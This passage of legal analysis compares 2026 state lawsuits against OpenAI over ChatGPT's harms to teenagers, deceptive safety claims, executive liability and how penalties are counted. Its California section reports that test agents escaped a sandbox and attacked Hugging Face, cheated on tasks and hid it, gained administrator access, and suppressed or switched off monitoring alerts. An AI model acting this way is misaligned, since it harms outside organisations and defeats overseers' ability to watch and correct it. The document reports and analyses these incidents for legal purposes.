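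The ban on self-improving models is even harder to apply. It could stop much of OpenAI's ordinary work if a model that writes code for its successor counts as improving itself, but might stop very little if the term covers only a model that retrains itself with no human involvement. There is also no accepted test for proving to a judge that a model will act in line with human values, and no agreement on whose values count. Since OpenAI would have to supply the proof, the ban could last indefinitely. People who think self-improving AI is too dangerous to build may welcome that result, but it is a very broad restriction to base on a deceptive trade statute.

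It is unclear whether Arizona wants the same restrictions. Platformer, citing Reuters, attributed the request about self-improving models to the states as a group, but Xinhua wrote that only "some" of the legal demands included it. Stan's account confirms the two requests only for Arkansas. Arizona's complaint plausibly has similar language, given the shared drafting. If Arizona makes both requests, its court will have the same difficulty connecting research in San Francisco to the sale or advertisement of a service in Arizona.

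### OpenAI's protections for teenagers

OpenAI answered all eight suits with one statement, in which it called its age-specific protections "industry-leading" and said many other AI products lack them. It conceded that no system can be perfect, a line Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. In August 2026, the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter guardrails and parental controls. The teen safeguards aim to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit material, and ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions.

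OpenAI also told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that on average they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are a reasonable reply to the suggestion that ChatGPT resembles social media for most teenagers, but they are weak evidence about the ones in danger. If 95 out of 100 teenagers spent five minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other five spent three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also talk to it about suicide.

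The new protections came only two months before the suits, so they cannot show that OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. A judge Arizona asks to order changes will want to know which protections are still missing, and the most likely gap is in identifying teenagers. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission, but these rules don't protect a child who claims to be an adult unless the age prediction tool identifies the child as a minor. By early December, news outlets had reported no rulings in Arizona's case.

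ChatGPT for Teens may even add to OpenAI's legal trouble in Arkansas. The state's privacy act applies to services directed at teenagers, whether or not the company knows a user's age. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT as a whole is for everyone, but that will be harder to argue about ChatGPT for Teens.

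## California, November 2026: AI agents that left their test environment

California's lawsuit of 16 November is mainly about how OpenAI develops and tests its models, whereas the Texas, Florida and Arizona lawsuits are mainly about what happens when people use ChatGPT. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ran dangerous experiments without proper containment or supervision, and that AI agents escaped from these experiments and broke into other organisations' computers.

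Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters, so California also avoids the difficulty of asking a distant court to supervise research there.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the July incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and "entirely foreseeable", but also alleges that OpenAI's models do not behave predictably. These claims are compatible because a developer can foresee that a model could leave a poorly secured test environment without being able to predict its specific actions.

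### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep AI agents away from outside systems. Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California alleges that around 1,200 agents used a message board and that about 700 of them then joined the attack, according to Headwaters Wire. Those 700 took roughly 17,600 hostile actions, or about 25 each. The state also cites an independent investigation, which found that the agents broke in to cheat on their assigned tasks and then tried to conceal it, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026).

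OpenAI had deliberately removed some of the usual protections. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) objected that the company ran the test "without production classifiers", the automatic filters that stop released models from attempting serious cyberattacks. Developers have good reason to test a model this way, because testing only the protected version would not show what the model could do if someone stole it or got around the filters.

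California's criticism is therefore stronger on containment than on the missing filters. Without filters, the main protections left were the sandbox and the people watching it, and the state alleges that both failed. Iowa's letter describes an escape through a software vulnerability. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring the signs would mean that OpenAI knew about the danger, while missing them would mean that it was careless.

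OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. That helps the company deny that it knowingly let the attack continue, but it is also close to an admission that its monitoring did not work. Weak monitoring may be common in the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

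### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the attack by 22 July but had given few details. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it. The next day a spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after OpenAI finished a review with outside advisers, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details so the rest of the industry could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

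Iowa's letter was part of a joint effort by several attorneys general. They asked OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also wanted protection for employees who report harmful conduct.

More incidents became public in September, including the access to Australia's Medicare portal that Florida cites in its motion. OpenAI has also disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

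California also alleges that "swarms" of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. This attack did less obvious damage to outsiders than the one on Hugging Face, but it may be more worrying, because agents with that much access could in principle interfere with the systems meant to monitor them.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents about 80 times during testing, which is the most quoted number in the case. The state writes "over 80 times" in the complaint and "at least 80" in its press release. OpenAI's public log lists only 28 incidents, according to Focal News, so roughly two-thirds of the 80 seem to be missing from it. The state does not name the affected organisations but says they include city, state and foreign government institutions, a federal agency, a law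 enforcement agency, schools or universities, and small businesses.

The number does not show how serious the incidents were. An attack by 700 agents and a single agent opening a website it should not have may each count as one incident. It is also unclear how many tests OpenAI ran, or whether it used the same definition for the log as for its answer to the state. Still, OpenAI has admitted that losses of control happened repeatedly, so California does not have to prove it. The gap between 28 and 80 also supports the allegation that the company told the public less than it knew.

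### The state's investigation

Bonta's office opened its investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 for more information about the security of its models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The office sued less than seven weeks later.

In the complaint, California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and describes the company's response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Redactions can be legitimate, since a detailed description of a break-in may reveal a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed, but that is a better reason to withhold details from the public than from a law enforcement agency, which can keep them confidential.

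The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena without suing. The lawsuit lets his office do more, including question OpenAI's employees under oath about what they saw before the attack. But suing also meant that California had to write its complaint before seeing much evidence from inside the company.

### The Unfair Competition Law

A business practice violates the UCL if it is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and California needs to prove only one of these. The first page of its complaint cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance.

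**Fraudulent.** The state has to show that the public is likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. California alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, robust monitoring, and sandboxes strong enough to hold the models. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks. These claims are easier to check than the safety slogans in the Texas and Florida cases because they concern specific facts, such as whether anyone was watching the agents.

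In 2002, California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes could be commercial speech, and therefore subject to the UCL, although they were not about the shoes themselves. Nike later settled with the man who had sued. In a 2011 case about locks labelled "Made in U.S.A.", the same court accepted that buyers can care where a product comes from even if it works well. These rulings are relevant because OpenAI might object that nobody buys ChatGPT because of how the company runs its laboratory. A hospital deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents into its computers would probably think about sandboxes, though a parent choosing a homework helper may never do so.

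California's courts have not settled on one definition of **unfair**. Some judges weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, others look for a conflict with a policy in existing law, and others use the federal test of substantial and unavoidable injury. The state's theme is that outsiders should not have to bear the burden of OpenAI's risks. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

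That argument fits the facts well, since Hugging Face could not have inspected OpenAI's sandbox or asked for a better one. OpenAI can respond that testing reveals dangers before release and that models that find security flaws help defenders repair them. California can accept those benefits and argue that OpenAI could have had nearly all of them with a stronger sandbox and someone watching it. It does not have to show that testing does more harm than good.

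A business practice is **unlawful** under the UCL if it breaks another law. California's computer crime statute covers people who *knowingly* access a system without permission, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. Nuisance law is more promising because maintaining a public nuisance is a misdemeanour in California, so proof of the nuisance claim could also establish an unlawful practice. A failure to follow the Preparedness Framework might also break California's frontier AI statute, though the state does not cite that law on the first page of the complaint.

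### Can a risk be a public nuisance?

In California, a public nuisance has to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the interference has to be both substantial and unreasonable. The agents have already done some damage, but the harm California fears most has not happened. The state is worried about power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

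Courts sometimes let a state bring a nuisance claim before any harm has occurred. In 1851 Tennessee's highest court held that a store of gunpowder in a crowded part of Nashville was a nuisance because it endangered the neighbours. But a remote possibility of harm is not enough. In 1996 a California appeals court rejected a nuisance claim over old oil in the soil near the city of Tracy, largely because the evidence did not show a real hazard to the public.

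Three more recent rulings applied California's nuisance law to large companies.

| Ruling | Alleged nuisance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead paint, state appeals court, 2017 | Three companies or their predecessors promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it poisoned children | The companies had to pay for inspecting and repairing homes built before 1951 |
| Opioid manufacturers, Orange County trial court, 2021 | Misleading marketing contributed to an epidemic of addiction | The manufacturers won, because the local governments had not proved that the marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions |
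| Walgreens, federal trial court in San Francisco, 2022 | Pharmacies filled suspicious opioid prescriptions without proper checks | Walgreens was liable, and later settled |

The lead paint ruling helps California most. In many of the homes, no one had been poisoned, but the court approved a fund to make them safer because abatement is meant to remove a hazard before it does more harm. The state can make the same argument about systems that OpenAI's agents have not attacked yet.

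With lead paint, however, doctors had decades of evidence about what lead does to children and could estimate how many would be poisoned if nobody acted. Nobody has comparable figures for the risk AI agents pose to power grids. The paint was also still on the walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face is over, so OpenAI can argue that there is nothing left to abate. California would answer that the nuisance is the way OpenAI still tests its models, and that the models are becoming more capable. That answer depends on how much OpenAI has really changed since July.

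The lead paint companies were liable partly because they knew about the hazard when they promoted the paint. California similarly alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those general warnings do not show that the company knew this particular sandbox was weak. The signs it allegedly ignored or missed in the preceding weeks would be much better evidence, if the state can prove that someone at OpenAI saw them.

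The opioid manufacturers won because doctors stood between their advertisements and the patients, and many prescriptions were medically appropriate. That reasoning should help OpenAI less, since no independent decision-maker stood between its agents and Hugging Face. The Walgreens ruling is a closer match because the judge faulted the company for failing to investigate warning signs. Neither trial court decision binds the judge in San Francisco.

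OpenAI's best objection to the nuisance claim may be that the agents did not violate a *public* right. A company's right to keep intruders out of its computers is private, so 80 break-ins could be 80 private wrongs. The lead paint companies raised a similar objection about private homes, but the court rejected it and treated housing as a resource on which the whole community depends. The internet seems to fit that description at least as well, particularly if the agents entered public bodies' systems as well as a private company's.

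A judge could therefore find a nuisance based on the break-ins alone, without deciding whether an agent might one day shut down a power grid. That larger risk matters more in choosing a remedy. It is easy to justify requiring OpenAI to monitor its tests properly after what happened in July, but an order restricting which models it may develop would depend much more on harm that has not occurred.

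### The defendants and the orders

California is suing the Foundation, the Group and "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add people or companies once it learns who they are. Altman is not a named defendant.

The state wants an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, disgorgement, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the injunction as court-ordered changes to the company's practices, and Focal News mentions stronger oversight of agent testing and fuller disclosure of incidents. Barmann also reports a claim for damages, but this is probably a mistake, since the UCL does not provide for damages and the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, penalties and "other equitable relief".

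If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000 between them. The state could ask for far more by counting each misleading statement, or each person who saw one, as a violation. Disgorgement will be difficult because experimental models earn no money, so California would have to tie OpenAI's revenue from commercial products to the assurances about testing.

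An order requiring fuller disclosure may be the most useful. Organisations that do not know an agent entered their systems cannot check what it changed or copied. A judge could require OpenAI to notify each of them without publishing their names or describing their weaknesses.

### OpenAI's reply and the changes since July

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He called the problem misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend, and said the company takes it seriously.

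He is right that other companies have had such incidents. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a UCL case in the same court against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia's paywalled vote count data, both of which news outlets attributed to Anthropic's models. Neither incident resembles an attack by hundreds of agents over two and a half days. To sue under the UCL, the nonprofits, unlike Bonta, must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice it is suing over.

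OpenAI has changed its testing considerably since the attack. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. California says OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, about halfway through.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI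 as for aviation or nuclear power. That admission is fair but leaves open how good the documentation has to be before training can continue.

Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October OpenAI cut off internet access for frontier models during training. In a November account published two days after California sued, OpenAI added that its strongest models continually test the containment and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

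These are substantial improvements, but they do not fully address what went wrong in July. The agents escaped from an environment that was already supposed to be isolated, so a ban on internet access works only if the sandbox can enforce it. A 35-second stop is of little use until somebody notices the problem, and in July OpenAI found out from the victim, after an attack that had lasted days. Better detection would probably have limited the damage more than a faster shutdown.

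The changes will still help OpenAI in court. California judges generally do not issue injunctions against conduct that has ended and is unlikely to recur, and the state's evidence rules limit the use of later safety improvements as proof of earlier fault. Bonta can respond that OpenAI made the changes voluntarily and could reverse them. The September incident also helps him, because a model reached the internet two months after the Hugging Face attack, when the company already had strong reason to be careful. News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December.

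### What California had already secured in 2025

Bonta had some influence over OpenAI before any of this happened. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and OpenAI began as a charity. When it restructured in October 2025, Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had both investigated the plan. Bonta agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with his office. Its main terms were these:

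- The nonprofit Foundation stays in control of the for-profit Group and can appoint and remove its directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the Group's safety practices and can stop the release of a model.

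OpenAI also committed to staying in California.

The July attack exposed a weakness in these terms, because the committee's most specific power is over releases and does not apply to agents that escape during testing. But its general oversight included how the company ran its tests, and it later supervised OpenAI's review of the incident. That role gives California a reason to sue the Foundation as well as the Group, which does the research.

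Putting growth ahead of safety, as California alleges OpenAI did, would also be hard to reconcile with the second term. If California proves the allegation, the Group's directors may have broken a promise to the attorney general as well as misled the public. But the memorandum is not a statute, and breaking it would not by itself make a practice unlawful under the UCL. Bonta could instead bring a separate case to enforce the memorandum or the Foundation's charitable purpose, without having to prove deception or a public nuisance.

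## The four complaints side by side

The table compares the four lawsuits. Florida's row includes the orders it added in September.

| State | Date and court | Laws | Main harms alleged | Defendants | Orders sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 23 October 2026, Collin County | DTPA, SCOPE Act | Deception about safety, harm to users, missing parental tools | Six OpenAI entities, Altman | No minors, outside approval of new models, penalties |
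| Florida | 1 June 2026, Highlands County | FDUTPA, negligence, product liability, fraud, nuisance | Deaths and injuries, deception, children's data | Five OpenAI entities, Altman | Warnings, parental consent, damages, penalties; later, no minors and a halt to new models without safeguards |
| Arizona | 14 October 2026, Maricopa County | Consumer Fraud Act, reportedly nuisance | Deception about safety, harm to teenagers and adults | OpenAI; apparently not Altman | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties |
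| California | 16 November 2026, San Francisco | UCL, public nuisance | Attacks by escaped agents, deception about testing | Foundation, Group | Safer testing, abatement, disgorgement, penalties |

### What each state gains and gives up by its choice of laws

Florida can lose several of its ten counts and still win. If a jury decided that OpenAI had described ChatGPT honestly, Texas would have little left besides its children's count, while Florida could still argue that the product was dangerous and that OpenAI was careless. But Florida also gives OpenAI more counts to attack before trial, and it has to prove things that Texas doesn't, such as the cause of a particular death.

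The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls the product liability claim the most consequential part of the complaint, and the claim could matter well beyond Florida's case. Many of the roughly 80 suits that Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted in October come from people who blame ChatGPT for an injury or a death, and they too may need a court to treat a chatbot as a product. An appeals court ruling on that question would bind Florida's trial courts, and either families or OpenAI, depending on the outcome, could cite it in other states. Texas made no product liability claim, so its case cannot settle the question.

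Arizona's choice looks closer to Texas's. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, Platformer expected the October suits to depend more on OpenAI's honesty about ChatGPT than on defects in it. Arizona may also have a nuisance claim. Stanciuc, citing Reuters, reported that the eight states accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, but other accounts of Arizona's suit mention only consumer fraud.

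Texas did not bring a nuisance claim, so it has to connect the shootings in its petition to something OpenAI told the public about its safeguards. Florida can sue over the same violence directly. But Texas avoids a long argument about how far nuisance law extends, which Florida and California may have to win both at trial and on appeal.

California gave up the chance of a jury. In 2020 its Supreme Court held that a judge decides UCL cases, even when the government seeks civil penalties, and judges also decide whether to order abatement. Texas and Florida have asked for juries. Each state may have the decision-maker it wants, since a jury is likely to react strongly to the death of a teenager, while much of California's evidence will be computer logs and technical testimony.

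California's suit also leaves out ChatGPT's effects on children. Bonta is evidently interested in the subject, since he and Delaware's attorney general wrote to OpenAI about it in September 2025. He could still bring a separate case.

### Four kinds of harm and the evidence for each

**Injury to users.** A state has to show that conversations with ChatGPT can make people more likely to hurt themselves or others, and that they did so in a particular case. The best evidence on the first point would probably be OpenAI's own comparisons between versions of its models. If similar users showed more signs of crisis with one version than with another, that would be much stronger evidence than surveys of people who chose how much to use ChatGPT. OpenAI's estimate that over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning does not establish whether ChatGPT increases the risk, because many of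 those users would have been suicidal anyway.

For a particular death, Florida will need the same evidence as a family suing on its own. It can at least cite a shooting that happened in Florida. Of the three incidents Texas relies on, only Sam Nelson's death has a reported connection to Texas.

**Deception of buyers.** The state needs the exact words, date and audience of the claim, and evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time. For a vague claim such as "safe by default", both sides would probably commission surveys that show people the advertisement and ask what they think it means.

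The Florida Attorney General quotes one claim that is precise enough to test. OpenAI wrote that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on "realistic data science tasks". But the claim may be true, and OpenAI presumably has test results to support it.

Some of Florida's other evidence is weaker than it looks. The state cites a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that found wild falsehoods, including a statement that school shootings are "a perfect tool for the deep state". Users had shared these conversations through public links, so the review cannot show how often ChatGPT makes such errors.

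Florida also cites a 2025 experiment in which people chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5, without being told which was which, and more often judged the model to be the human. The researchers had told the model to play a human character. ChatGPT users know they are talking to a model, so the experiment gives only limited support to the allegation that ChatGPT's human manner deceives them.

The harm involving children's data is probably the easiest to prove. An investigator can open an account as a 12-year-old and record every screen, and OpenAI's records should show what it collected and whether it used the conversations for training. The state does not have to prove that a child suffered or that a parent believed an advertisement. The difficult legal question is whether OpenAI knew that the user was a child or, in Texas, whether the SCOPE Act covers ChatGPT at all.

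Florida alleges that ChatGPT itself often prompts people for private information about their health, finances and relationships. If that is right, it supports an order to collect less information, as well as one to ask parents first. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists such a limit, "meaningful data minimization", among the orders Florida wants.

**Danger to third parties from development.** California needs network logs, the design of the test environment, records from the victims, and testimony about who was watching the agents. OpenAI has already admitted some of what the state must prove. It said its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

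To justify an order about future testing, the state also has to show that the danger continues. Boone describes two newer pieces of evidence in the complaint. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both came after OpenAI began tightening its safeguards, so they help California answer the argument that the problem ended in July.

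Evidence about larger disasters will be much harder to find. Idaho, which sued on the same day as Arizona, writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Idaho cannot prove that with logs of past break-ins, and a judge would have to rely on experts who disagree widely about how likely such a collapse is.

### When an executive is personally liable

Smalley called Texas's attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual, although Florida had made the same attempt in June. Under the test federal courts have developed for Federal Trade Commission cases, a judge can issue an injunction against an executive who took part in the deception or had the authority to control it. To make the executive pay, the commission must also show that he or she knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected the deception and avoided finding out. In 1989 a federal appeals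 court applied this test to the two men who ran a company selling holidays by telephone, and held both them and the company liable.

Florida's approach is similar, because FDUTPA requires judges to give great weight to the federal decisions. A Florida appeals court held in 2008 that a plaintiff must allege that the individual directly participated in the improper dealings, and courts have since also considered control. To obtain a civil penalty, Florida would also have to prove that Altman himself knew or should have known that the conduct was deceptive or unfair.

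Texas law is stricter with people who make the false statement themselves. In 2002 the Texas Supreme Court held that a home builder's sales agent could be personally liable under the DTPA for what he had told buyers about their lots, even though he was doing his job. The buyers did not have to prove that he knew the statements were false. Texas law is less clear about an executive who controlled a misleading campaign but said nothing himself. Altman's own statements therefore matter more to Texas's case, while Florida can rely more on his control over the product.

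Altman has made a factual claim about safety that Texas could test against OpenAI's internal data. On 14 October 2025, he wrote on X that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions on ChatGPT. His description of GPT-5 as a team of experts in your pocket, by contrast, is probably sales talk. Less than two weeks after the X post, the company published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. The estimate does not prove Altman wrong, because it counts what users wrote, not how ChatGPT responded.

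Florida alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release. The state's claim that he "controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the unlawful behaviour merely restates the legal test. The account of GPT-4o's rushed launch is more useful because it describes a specific decision that Altman allegedly made over his staff's objections.

Courts have wanted that kind of detail. In November 2024 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling the social media cases in Oakland, dismissed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, from a group of suits brought by families. She held that controlling the company was not enough by itself, and that the families had alleged too little about his own part in concealing the risks to children.

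### Whether Texas and Florida can judge a Californian

Altman lives in California. A court in Texas or Florida therefore has jurisdiction over him only if he directed conduct at that state and the claims are related to that conduct. The judge has to examine Altman's contacts with the state separately from OpenAI's.

In 1984 the US Supreme Court let an actress sue two *National Enquirer* journalists in California, although they worked in Florida. They had written about her life in California, and the magazine sold more copies there than in any other state. Altman's decisions about ChatGPT affected users everywhere, which makes it harder to show that he aimed those decisions at Texas or Florida. His trip to Abilene in 2025 to promote OpenAI's Texas data centre is unlikely to help Texas's case, because the suit is not about the data centre.

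Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including thousands in Highlands County. That should give Florida's courts jurisdiction over the companies that provide the service, but it is weak evidence that Altman himself did anything in the state.

Florida also has an unhelpful precedent. In 1993 its Supreme Court considered a suit by a woman who was attacked at a Florida 7-Eleven and blamed the president of the company behind the chain, who lived in Texas, for inadequate security. The court held that Florida had no jurisdiction over him for decisions he made elsewhere as a company officer, but suggested that fraud or other intentional misconduct would be different.

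Altman can use that ruling especially against the negligence counts. Florida would fit the exception more easily if it had accused him of fraud, but the fraud count is the only one of the ten that does not name him, probably because the statement about keeping teens "safe by default" came from OpenAI's LinkedIn account. Florida can still argue that the "reckless and willful conduct" it alleges elsewhere is serious enough. If Altman denies the alleged contacts in a sworn statement, Florida will have to produce sworn evidence well before trial.

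Texas law is somewhat more favorable to the state. Texas courts have generally not let an executive's corporate role protect him when the plaintiff sues over his own misconduct. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court also allowed the state to sue Volkswagen's German parent over software changes to cars in Texas after their sale, even though the company had treated cars in other states the same way. By analogy, it should not matter that Altman approved the same ChatGPT for everybody. But Volkswagen was a company whose distribution network reached Texas, and the state would have to show that Altman personally directed some activity there.

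New Mexico originally sued Zuckerberg as well as Meta, but Judge Biedscheid removed him from the case in 2024. The judge thought that an expensive and uncertain fight over jurisdiction was a poor use of the court's time when the claims against Meta were going ahead anyway. New Mexico went on to win $942 million in the case.

In both Texas and Florida, Altman could appeal immediately if a judge ruled that the court had jurisdiction over him. In Texas, such an appeal can also delay the trial. News outlets had reported no ruling on jurisdiction in either state by early December.

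### What naming Altman or the Foundation could achieve

An injunction against OpenAI would normally bind its officers once they knew about it, so Altman would have to obey it even if he were not a defendant. Naming him matters more if he leaves, because only an order against him personally could bind him at another AI company.

Naming him also makes it easier to question him under oath. Courts in Texas and Florida often protect senior executives from questioning unless they have knowledge nobody else can supply, but a defendant whose own decisions are at issue has a harder time claiming that protection.

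The effect on his personal finances may be small. Delaware law lets a company cover an executive's legal costs, and often what he has to pay, if he acted in good faith. A finding that he deliberately deceived people would make that difficult. That risk could push OpenAI to settle, especially if it wants to sell shares to the public. When Florida sued, OpenAI was expected to file for a stock market listing within weeks, according to The Next Web.

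Chat GPT Is Eating the World raises the possibility that the lawsuits could bankrupt OpenAI. In that case, a state could still try to collect from Altman or from any OpenAI entity that was not bankrupt. The risk of bankruptcy seems a minor reason to sue Altman, since OpenAI is valued at over $1.4 trillion.

California left Altman out, and Arizona apparently did too. Neither state has publicly given a reason. California's choice is more surprising because Altman lives there, so its courts clearly have jurisdiction over him, and its judges have held individuals liable under the UCL for practices they took part in and controlled. Bonta may have lacked evidence about Altman's role, since the state says OpenAI withheld most of what it asked for. He might also want to avoid a dispute over Altman's personal responsibility when the orders he seeks concern how the company runs its tests. The placeholder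 defendants may let Bonta add Altman later if evidence shows he was involved.

California and Florida both sued the Foundation, which controls the Group. A judge could therefore require the Foundation's safety committee to check that the Group follows the court's order, and could hold the Foundation responsible if it did not.

The Foundation also has valuable assets. It owned about 26% of the Group after the October 2025 restructuring. But a penalty against it would be paid with charitable money, which Bonta's office is supposed to protect. He therefore has good reason to seek most of the money from the Group and use the case against the Foundation mainly to improve its oversight.

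## What penalties and court orders could do

All four states' consumer statutes set penalties per violation, so the total depends mostly on what a court counts as one violation. A single penalty would be trivial for a company that Texas values at over $1.4 trillion.

| State | Maximum per violation | Higher maximum for some victims |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | $10,000 | Up to $250,000 more if the conduct was calculated to take money or property from someone aged 65 or over |
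| Florida | $10,000, if willful | $15,000 if the victim is 60 or over, has a disability or belongs to a military family |
| Arizona | $10,000, if willful | None |
| California | $2,500 for each defendant | Another $2,500 if the victim is 65 or over or has a disability |

None of the four states' laws sets a higher penalty for violations that affect children in general, although children are central to three of the suits. Some of the other states that sued in October rely on laws with higher limits. According to Radar Digital, Nebraska is seeking $50,000 per violation under a law on digital services for minors, and Iowa is seeking up to $40,000 under its consumer fraud law, while Idaho is seeking only $5,000.

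The figures in the table are maximums. A Texas jury can award less, and must consider how much is needed to deter future violations and how the penalty would affect the defendant's finances.

### How courts count violations

California's courts have the most developed rules for counting violations. In a 1973 case about a company that sold encyclopedias door to door, the state's Supreme Court held that each person the salesmen misled was one violation, however many false statements that person heard. In a later case about misleading price comparisons by the online retailer Overstock.com, the judge counted violations by day instead, and the penalty came to about $6.8 million.

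Judges have also used the number of communications to count violations. In 2020 a San Diego judge found that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. He counted about 275,000 violations, based largely on how often the company had circulated misleading material, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court later cut the total from $344 million to $302 million because the state had not proved what the company's sales representatives said in conversation. A state that wants a penalty for every ChatGPT conversation could have the same difficulty.

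Texas has few published rulings on how to count violations under the DTPA, so the judge in Collin County may look at federal ones. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that each letter in a *Reader's Digest* mass mailing was a separate violation of a Federal Trade Commission order. But a high count does not guarantee a large penalty. There were nearly 18 million letters, and the penalty was $1.75 million, or about 10 cents a letter.

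Texas's broad reading of the DTPA may work against it when violations are counted. Under that reading, as Bracewell and Syed describe it, the audience is irrelevant to liability, so OpenAI can argue that each statement is one violation however many people saw it. Texas would rather count users. It could also try to count ChatGPT's replies, since it alleges that they falsely suggest human feelings, or paid subscriptions, which would leave out users of the free version.

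In the California case, the maximum penalty for even the July attack alone depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At one violation per dataset, the two defendants would together owe at most $25,000. Counting each of the 700 agents as a violation would raise the maximum to $3.5 million, and counting each of their 17,600 hostile actions would raise it to $88 million.

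### An illustration with one million violations

Suppose OpenAI showed 200 misleading advertisements over 1,000 days, and they misled one million users in each state. These numbers are invented. The table gives the maximum penalty under each method of counting, excluding the extra penalties for misleading older or disabled people.

| State | One million users | 1,000 days | 200 advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
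| Texas, Florida or Arizona (each) | $10 billion | $10 million | $2 million |
| California, one defendant | $2.5 billion | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| California, two defendants | $5 billion | $5 million | $1 million |

Counting advertisements instead of users divides the total by 5,000, although OpenAI's conduct is the same.

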